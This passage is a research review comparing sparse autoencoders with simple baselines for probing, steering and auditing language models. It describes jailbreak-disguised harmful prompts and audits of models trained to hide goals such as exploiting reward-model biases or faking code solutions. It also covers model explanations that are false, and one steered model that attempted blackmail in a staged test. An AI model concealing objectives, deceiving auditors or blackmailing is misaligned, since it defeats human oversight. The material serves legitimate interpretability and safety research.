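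In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single sparse autoencoder latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description mentioned statistics and measurements, but the latent was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. When the researchers checked the last character of each text, they found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space. A probe could therefore appear to recognise AI writing by relying on how the texts ended.

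To see whether an ordinary probe would have revealed the same cue, they ran their probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores, most of which were punctuation marks. This method requires a large sample of text and someone to read the results, but no SAE. It is a much better baseline than Anthropic's inspection of single dimensions because it examines the direction the probe uses.

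SAEs still have some practical advantages for this work. Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and examples for many latents, so an SAE may be quicker to use. An ordinary probe combines everything into one score, and its top examples may reveal only the strongest pattern. An SAE probe keeps its inputs separate, which could make a second or third accidental pattern easier to see. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. A suitable test would hide several accidental patterns in a dataset and give people the same time to find them with each method.

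### Detecting harmful requests

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Smith and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether SAE probes would do better than dense ones when users disguised harmful requests in new ways. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, taking the harmful ones from a collection built to test safety training and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned some into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

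The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used different disguises. Two jailbreaks appeared only in this set, as did harmless requests to repeat a text in capitals or suggest synonyms for its main words. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words or particular jailbreaks would make many mistakes.

Dense probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and on new prompts of the same kind, and above 0.999 on out-of-distribution prompts. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly as well as dense probes on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

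Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. In some cases, the best single latent from these SAEs came close to the dense probe on out-of-distribution prompts. Adding the harmful prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, and neither did first resetting some of its latents so they could learn new concepts.

When Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on activations rebuilt by the SAE, the AUC on familiar kinds of prompt was only 0.002 lower than with the original activations. On out-of-distribution prompts it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the retrained SAE. An AUC of about 0.95 instead of 0.999 means that the probe ranks roughly one in 20 pairs of positive and negative prompts wrongly, instead of one in 1,000. The SAE had kept enough information to separate familiar kinds of prompt but had lost some of what the dense probe needed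 for new kinds.

Because the dense probe was almost perfect, an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a simple probe can detect this kind of request and that these SAEs made the task harder, but it doesn't test how SAE probes perform where dense probes struggle. The datasets on which ordinary baselines left more room for improvement are more informative about that, and on average SAE probes did not help there either.

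### A success with private customer data

The clearest result in favour of SAE probes comes from a commercial project. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The developers could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained the probes on text generated by a language model and tested them on real messages in English and Japanese.

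The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model. On synthetic messages like those used in training, the probes could rely on the format they had learned. Real messages varied more in length and layout, and the SAE probes, which Rakuten put into use, lost less accuracy on them than probes on raw activations. The SAE probes also beat attention probes, the kind of baseline that had removed much of the SAE advantage in the 113-dataset study.

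Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests several reasons for it. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in other studies. The probes had to label individual tokens, not whole texts. The SAE had about 33,000 latents, or eight per activation dimension, compared with about 32 per dimension in many earlier SAEs, and a smaller set may split concepts less finely. Much of the data was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. In a comparison by language, SAE probes did better on Japanese and mixed data but not on English alone. The SAEs in that comparison differed in design, so language may not be the only reason. Still, the main SAE was trained on both English and Japanese text, which may have helped it avoid latents that work only in English, like the "living room" latent.

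Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, reported this result for one task, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. A smaller language model fine-tuned on the same task found exact matches as well as the SAE probes did, and it did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire still prefers probes because developers can add new ones with little extra compute, without retraining a model or affecting its other tasks. That is a reasonable argument for probes in general, but the argument for SAE probes in particular depends on how well they handled real data, and other teams would need to find the same effect on data they can share.

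### How much the objections explain

One objection to the 113-dataset study is that it used the same layer for every task. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favours the baselines. A model might represent a concept with a few directions at layer 12 and spread it over many by layer 20. A dense probe can still combine those directions, but a probe limited to 16 latents may not be able to. It would be fairer to choose each method's layer using validation data, though nobody has shown that this would change the result.

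Another objection is that people chose the concepts being tested, and there is no reason to expect a language model to have a latent for, say, headlines that ran on the front page. On almost all the datasets, SAE probes improved steadily as they used more latents, which suggests the information was usually spread over many of them. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect list of the model's own concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know which features matter.

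The objection is weaker for tasks where the SAE had a suitable latent. The "living room" latent was almost perfect on English text, but so was the dense probe. Concepts simple enough to get their own latent may also be easy for a dense probe to find. Marks's objection that the comparison tested a theory about classifiers more than it tested SAEs also applies here.

A simpler explanation for the poor results, from Peng and colleagues, is that an SAE can only lose information, so a classifier that uses its output has less to work with. Experiments by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic support this. When they added to the latents a score based on the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild, the classifier matched one using raw activations in cases where it had been behind. A classifier using only the leftover part did about as well as one using the latents. They suggest this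 is because the SAE underestimates how strongly its latents are active, so traces of every concept remain in the leftover part.

But losing information does not always hurt a classifier. If an SAE discarded only irrelevant details, a probe trained on few examples should do better, and the case for SAE probes rested on this possibility. Lost information therefore explains the results with plentiful data better than those with scarce data, where the SAEs must also have failed to isolate the relevant information well enough.

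Researchers have since tried to make SAEs preserve more of the information that probes use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an SAE trained for this purpose with an ordinary SAE of closely matched reconstruction error and sparsity, both on activations from Pythia 160M. On the same 113 tasks, probes using one, two or five latents did no better with the new SAE. Dense probes on the reconstructed activations also performed almost the same for both SAEs, so the new training had not preserved noticeably more information about these concepts. The result leaves open whether preserving more of that information would improve probes on SAE latents, and it comes from a single pair of SAEs on a small model.

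### Newer designs

To check whether the SAEs in the original study were too crude, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Several of the newer designs had been introduced as improvements in reconstruction, but newer designs overall did only slightly better under normal conditions, and the trend was not statistically significant.

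Tests from October 2026 gave similar results. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat earlier SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Results from the smaller benchmark alone would have made the new design look much better. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a way of learning directions that agree more closely between training runs. On the 113 tasks, probes using one or five of these directions did about as well as the best SAE probes.

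The most direct challenge to raw activations comes from *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, which questions how an SAE calculates its latents. An SAE's encoder does this in one quick step, using weights that are the same for every activation. The alternative, called sparse coding, solves a separate problem for each activation *x*, looking for the list of strengths *z* that minimises

$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

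where *D* holds the learned directions and the second term penalises the total strength. This takes many steps per activation, but it can correct a poor first guess about which directions are present.

On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the sparse-coding method beat a TopK SAE every time, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It beat the ordinary linear probe on six of the eight, with an average accuracy of 92.4% against 92.2%, but that gain is about as large as the measurement uncertainty. No SAE did better than the linear probe. These results hint that some of the difficulty lies in the SAE's encoder rather than in the idea of describing activations with a few directions. However, the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, and the method has not yet been tested on the scarce, mislabelled and translated data on which researchers had expected SAE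 probes to win.

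## Whether sparse autoencoders can steer a model as well as simple methods

A latent that detects a concept poorly might still be good at making a model write about it. Researchers can compare steering with a latent against steering with directions found in other ways, against training the model further, and against asking the model to mention the concept.

### How AxBench scores steering

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a mostly Stanford team. The team tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represents it. They also prepared 144 training examples per concept, at a cost of less than a cent. Half were answers that a language model had written to include the concept, and half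 were ordinary answers from the model under test.

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the strength that worked best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. A judge model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), for relevance to the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

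$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, steered Gemma with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and then warned against drinking too much. The judge gave the response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. When they steered with a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

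### The methods

In the prompting method, a language model writes a prompt to make Gemma include the concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the instruction. Finetuning trains Gemma on the 72 answers that contain the concept. Full finetuning changes all the weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations.

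Difference-in-means needs only two averages:

$$w = \text{mean activation with the concept} - \text{mean activation without it}$$

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is their difference, (2, 0). The researchers scale it to length 1 and add a multiple of it to the activations, as they do with an SAE latent. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction trained both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example answers.

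For SAE steering, they used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. They also tried a variant that ignores the description and picks the latent with the highest AUC on the 144 labelled examples, because the other methods could learn from such examples.

They tested four more directions. The first was the weights of a linear probe, and the second was a vector trained only to make the example answers more likely. The third came from PCA, which finds the direction along which the activations with the concept vary most. The fourth came from LAT, which does the same for differences between random pairs of activations.

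### The results

These are the average scores across the four layers. Full finetuning covers only 20 concepts per layer on the smaller model.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full finetuning | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
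| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win, and finetuning also beat it by a wide margin. Difference-in-means, the simplest way of calculating a direction, beat it on only 58.7% of concepts, and on 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model.

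A method that detects well can still steer poorly. The linear probe was one of the best methods at detection but one of the worst at steering. Using labels to choose the SAE's latents raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognise vocabulary. A classifier that simply counted words still scored 0.914, almost the same as the latents chosen with labels. Two methods that trace a classifier's output back to individual tokens did worse than guessing, at 0.426 and 0.246. The ranking of the methods changed little when only about 1% of texts contained the concepts.

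A low steering score can mean that a latent has little effect, or that its description is wrong. Suppose Neuronpedia describes a latent as "legal contracts", but amplifying it makes the model write numbered lists. Prompting the model with that description can still score 2 for the concept, while the SAE scores 0. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often name particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains part of the SAEs' poor performance.

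### Choosing latents by their effect

Four months later, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Latents are described by the texts that activate them, but amplifying a latent that responds to a word does not necessarily make the model say that word. One latent in an early layer of Gemma responded to the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". When they amplified a latent for hair in a later layer, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

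To tell the two kinds apart, they calculate an output score. They first use the model's unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours. Then they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. With *p* as that token's probability, *r* its rank and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

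$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

A latent that raises the probability of "hair" from almost zero to 0.8 has an output score of about 0.8. Calculating the score requires no examples of the concept. Few latents both responded to a set of words and promoted those same words, and the latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers.

Arad and colleagues tested steering on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement.

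Much of that improvement was there before Arad and colleagues removed any latents. Their unfiltered scores were 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, and filtering raised the first by 86% but the second by only 21%. They suggest that the part of the improvement not due to filtering may come from different instructions or an unstable judge. They also used a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged the ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response and then averages those means. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the responses first, which can raise the score but never lower it. For example, if one response scores 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2, AxBench's method gives 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2.

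Filtering also removes concepts, and Arad and colleagues compared the SAE's score on the remaining concepts with AxBench's published scores for other methods on all 500. They showed that some latents steer much better than others and that a test that takes little compute can find them. But the latent for the particular concept someone wants may fail that test.

### Which latents will steer

A unit's description is a weak guide to how steering with it will change a model's output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two units from a close relative of an SAE that both seemed to represent "green". Both were active when Claude read a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changed the answer, from green to red. The first was connected to later units involved in writing colour codes for web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for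 green and suppressed the first unit, the model gave the code for blue.

Anthropic's researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking units, with only one unit in each group able to change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. The error was 0 if it put the right unit first and 1 if it put it last, so guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each unit, the error was 0.457. Adding the tokens each unit promotes reduced it to 0.446, and adding its connections to later units reduced it to 0.355. This is a modest gain on a very small test, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. The team also used the connections to pick out one of several "desperation" units. Amplifying that unit, but none of the others, led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail in a staged scenario where it would normally refuse.

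Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked the same question about whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each one's average interpretability score with its average steering score. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

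They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 when they used the output score. The lead over the output score was larger on the two smaller models. However, they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so luck may account for some of the gain. After selection, the correlation with interpretability was 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. The uncertainty ranges before and after selection overlap, so the study is better evidence that the link is weak than that selection removes it.

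### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the choice of latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent predicted each tag, based on the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they chose the best of 20 steering strengths.

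On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference (around 0.6 on the 9B model). They still scored below prompting. Randomly sampled latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the improvement did not come from more generous scoring, which may partly explain the improvement Arad and colleagues found.

Removing the output score and using denser SAEs each made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for every latent, but *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. Since both studies tuned the strength, tuning can't explain much of the difference between their results. Tuning it for each latent is still sensible. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to amplify latents to make Gemma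 2 2B refuse ten percentage points more requests. In one layer, the required strength ranged from 2 to 10 on their scale, and 12 of 100 latents never produced that increase.

The choice of latents mattered more. Latents that matched a tag well steered better than random ones, even with their old Neuronpedia descriptions and without the output score. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by detection did not help. One likely reason is that AxBench had to find a latent for every concept on its list, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches.

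### Whether the task became easier

Prompting also scored clearly higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood them better, since "baseball" is a simpler request than many automatic descriptions. The judge may also have found them easier. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because SAE steering had mostly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, the only one of the three that depends on the label. That is good evidence that the latents produced the tagged topics. But easier concepts could also narrow the gap if prompting was already close to the maximum score and had less room to improve.

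The comparison with LoRA is weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench's 500 concepts and did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. If simpler labels helped both prompting and SAEs, they would probably have helped LoRA as well. The AxBench score for LoRA may also have been low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a much higher LoRA score on AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, 0.914 compared with about 0.64 originally. The two tests used different instructions and response lengths, so the scores are not directly comparable.

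The judge made mistakes that counted against the SAE. When steered with a latent for "training", the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and got 0 for the concept. With a latent for Spain, it wrote Spanish inside code and again got 0. In three of the four failures that Jørgensen and Hansen print, correcting the concept rating would still leave the overall score at 0, because the response also scored 0 for fluency or relevance.

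The result also has limits beyond the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model.

### What the labels cost

Selecting latents with labels weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs, that they don't need labels. Someone with posts tagged "baseball" can calculate a difference-in-means direction from those posts without an SAE. An SAE lets a researcher match every latent with every tag in one pass through a forum, but the researcher could also average the activations for every tag in the same pass. The missing experiment is a comparison of steering with those averages and steering with the selected latents on the same tags. Selecting latents by output score weakens the argument less, because the score needs no examples of the concept.

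Labels can still be useful for understanding the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They value it as a check on labels, because a label that also predicts what the model will write about when steered is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. The interpretations of BERT's neurons were accidents of this kind.

### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

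Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because Google trained Gemma to follow instructions. The AxBench scores fit this explanation. Between the 2B and the 9B model, prompting rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while SAE steering stayed at about 0.17. The larger model was better at following instructions, which didn't help SAE steering because it bypasses them.

Whether prompting is a fair baseline for SAE steering depends on the claim being tested. A developer who wants a chatbot to mention baseball doesn't care why prompting works, and should use it. But if the claim is that an SAE has found a direction the model uses for baseball, doing worse than a prompt is no evidence against it. Difference-in-means is a better baseline for that claim because it intervenes in the same way and differs only in how it finds the direction. Marks's view that steering is the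 wrong test for interpretability applies mainly to claims about practical usefulness.

Prompting has continued to do well on harder tasks. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on tasks such as answering in lowercase and deciding when to use a tool. Prompting beat every steering method tested at following instructions and at completing the next step of a task. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method made slightly better decisions about tools than prompting (42.0% against 40.5%) but succeeded less often at the follow-up (16.3% against 24.5%), so a test that stopped after the first decision would have favoured steering.

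At least one result favors sparse autoencoders. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) adjusted 100 latents at once in Gemma 2 9B, whereas *AxBench* adjusts one at a time. This scored higher than a prompt in five of seven conditions, but the paper reports the best of at least 34 combinations of settings for each condition, so some of the lead may be luck. Adjusting more latents also has limits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, with every existing method it tested for selecting latents, adding more of the top-ranked ones eventually stopped helping or made steering worse.

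*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with AxBench, trained interventions on a model's activations using pairs of answers with and without a concept. These interventions came much closer to prompting at adding a concept than earlier steering methods had. When used to keep a concept out of the answers, they also withstood jailbreaks that overcame a written instruction. This is a real advantage of working on activations, but it doesn't favour SAEs, because the interventions were learned from labelled pairs without using an SAE.

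### Removing knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested SAEs for unlearning on two small Gemma models, using questions about hazardous biology. Changing a single biology latent could make a model get some of the questions wrong, with little effect on other subjects.

Setting the latents to zero did not work, so the researchers had to give them negative values. Zeroing a latent only removes its contribution to the activation, while a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Removal may not have been enough because traces of the concept remained in other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

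Farrell and colleagues had to change several latents at once to remove several topics, and the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing finetuning method. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete. A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), argues that unlearning works when latents are fixed at chosen values only under certain conditions.

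## Whether the benchmarks measure what safety work needs

AxBench and the 113 probing datasets both start with a named concept and labelled examples of it. Safety researchers often have neither. Anthropic says its interpretability work is meant to find problems that are hard to see from outside a model, such as a difference between the reasoning a model writes down and what it is actually doing.

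### Four tasks, and what ordinary scores predict

One task in safety work is to find a goal that a model conceals. Investigators cannot train a probe for a goal they have not thought of, so a high probing score shows only that a method could confirm a correct guess. The same is true of a high steering score. Success depends more on whether a method helps an investigator pick out the right concept from thousands of irrelevant ones.

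Researchers also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. A probe might detect that recognition, but the model might have behaved well without it. Steering comes closer to testing this, because a researcher can suppress the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. However, AxBench scores steering vectors on how well they make a concept appear in fluent, relevant text. It doesn't test whether a vector can remove one concept and leave everything else unchanged, which this experiment requires.

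Safety work also needs to detect knowledge that a model withholds. Probing scores should be most informative here, since they measure whether an activation carries some piece of information. But benchmark labels usually record something visible in the text, and a probe trained on ordinary answers may fail on a model that has learned to conceal. Steering a model towards honesty may make it confess, but the confession may be false.

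The remaining task is to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue when every available example contains the cue. Suppose two latents each detect the cue perfectly, and the classifier's score is their sum:

$$s = g_1 + g_2$$

Each latent has an AUC of 1 and might steer well, but if a researcher removes only one, the classifier still depends entirely on the cue. To succeed, the researcher must find every important latent that carries the cue and spare those that carry the real signal.

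These are arguments about what the scores measure. To check them directly, researchers would have to score the same methods on both kinds of task and see whether the rankings agree.

### Removing a cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for the last of these tasks. They wanted a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. Ordinary training produced a classifier that sorted biographies by gender. The researchers identified the SAE latents it relied on, judged from their meanings which ones concerned gender, and removed those. The edited classifier identified professions accurately, although the researchers had used no biographies of male nurses or female professors to build it.

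Marks was impressed that a known gender cue could be removed without labelled data that separated it from the profession. He knew of only one other technique that could work without such data, the concept bottleneck network, which has to make its prediction through a list of concepts that people can understand. He doesn't regard discovering the cue as the main achievement, and is unsure that interpretability helps with discovering it.

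Deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well as SHIFT. This method needs a list of words but no biographies of male nurses, so the comparison is fair. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated cues. He still thinks the argument for using interpretability on such problems is sound, and it may be, but this experiment no longer gives it much support. The harder comparison he proposed could use a cue such as the tone of a biography.

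### Searching for a concealed objective

For their 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that had a concealed objective of exploiting what reward models, which score answers during training, favour. The model had learned that reward models favour some features that users don't, and it added these to its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and named Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

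Interpretability could connect the habits. When the model showed one of them, its activations also represented the idea of a reward model's bias, and this representation affected its output. That is stronger evidence of a common motive than a list of habits. But some behavioural techniques also worked well, and the researchers did not show that interpretability was the best way to win.

SAE methods at first seemed to be the leading methods for part of this work. Then semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words, proved a strong baseline for searching the training data. Marks took this almost entirely as a lesson about interpretability in general, because people could understand the training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised.

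A game with one model can't show which tools help in general, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

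The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
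| Summaries of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In each, another language model wrote and ran a variety of prompts for the technique. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave no gain (34.5% to 35.0%). The amount of preparation can therefore matter more than the technique. The internal tools had some preparation too, since the researchers filtered the SAEs' output over several rounds of development.

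On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

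SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose latents pointed the agent towards AI policy. With each of two tools that had no access to activations, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the SAEs produced the right evidence but did not help the agent. They produced a relevant latent about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested whether the model was faking its solutions.

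All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses. The benchmark therefore penalises a false lead only if it distracts the agent from the right answer. It also doesn't test whether the agent can conclude that nothing is wrong, which an auditor of a real model has to be able to do.

### Models that explain themselves

An internal tool may also seem useful because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and give a bound on what a tool can add:

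$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here *Y* is the model's answer to a new input *X*, *D* the answers the investigator has already seen, *V* the model's own explanation, and *W* the tool's output. *I* measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* to someone who already has *X*, *D* and *V*. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise the investigator's accuracy in predicting *Y* by at most 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats a truthful explanation, both *I* and the gain in accuracy are zero.

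To separate the two sources of information, Zhong and colleagues controlled what each model would say about itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. For instance, a model might decide whether to violate a safety policy by checking whether logging was off. A third of the models learned to state the true rule, a third learned to state a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with other information, and had to predict its decisions on new inputs. The percentages correct were:

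| Extra information | True explanation | False explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| SAE latents | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.3 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information affected the decision. It was the best internal tool, and it kept its advantage when the model's explanation was false. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. In a separate analysis, scores based on SAE latents did no better than guessing at identifying which pieces of information the rule used.

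A simple program that didn't look inside the model did almost as well as relevance patching. It took a majority vote among possible rules that fitted the ten decisions, and scored 76.3, 78.5 and 77.1 in the three conditions. The program had an advantage because it was designed around the fact that the hidden rule was a decision tree, which an auditor wouldn't know. Even so, the investigator might have gained much of the improvement by reasoning better about the ten decisions. Relevance patching had a clearer lead at identifying the information that mattered. With no explanation available, it scored 78 out of 100 on this, compared with 68 for the program and 62 for an investigator with no tool.

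An audit's outcome can also depend on what models reveal unprompted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor without internal tools examined models with planted biases. The auditor's success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias. Benchmarks will therefore favour behavioural tools if their models write down their biases, and leave more room for internal tools if they don't. Researchers should report how often the models do this alongside their results.

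### Secrets and hidden abilities

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to the user's gender, another obeyed an encoded instruction, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret.

When the researchers made the model continue a reply that began with words such as "My secret is", the auditor found the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time. SAEs also helped with both, but less than this method did. The auditor did badly with every technique when it asked directly about the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret internally, in which case the secret would not show up in its activations.

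The team also applied the internal tools to the original models, before any secret had been added. This didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the tools had picked up something from the secret-keeping training. But their performance depended on the training data. In an earlier draft of the study, internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the data contained little besides the secret, which distorted the model's activations. The team corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat.

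A model may also fail to report something it knows without hiding it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the period of a book, the age of a blogger and the native language of an essay's writer. They used a natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with access to a stronger model may not need the descriptions, but this isn't an option when auditing the strongest model.

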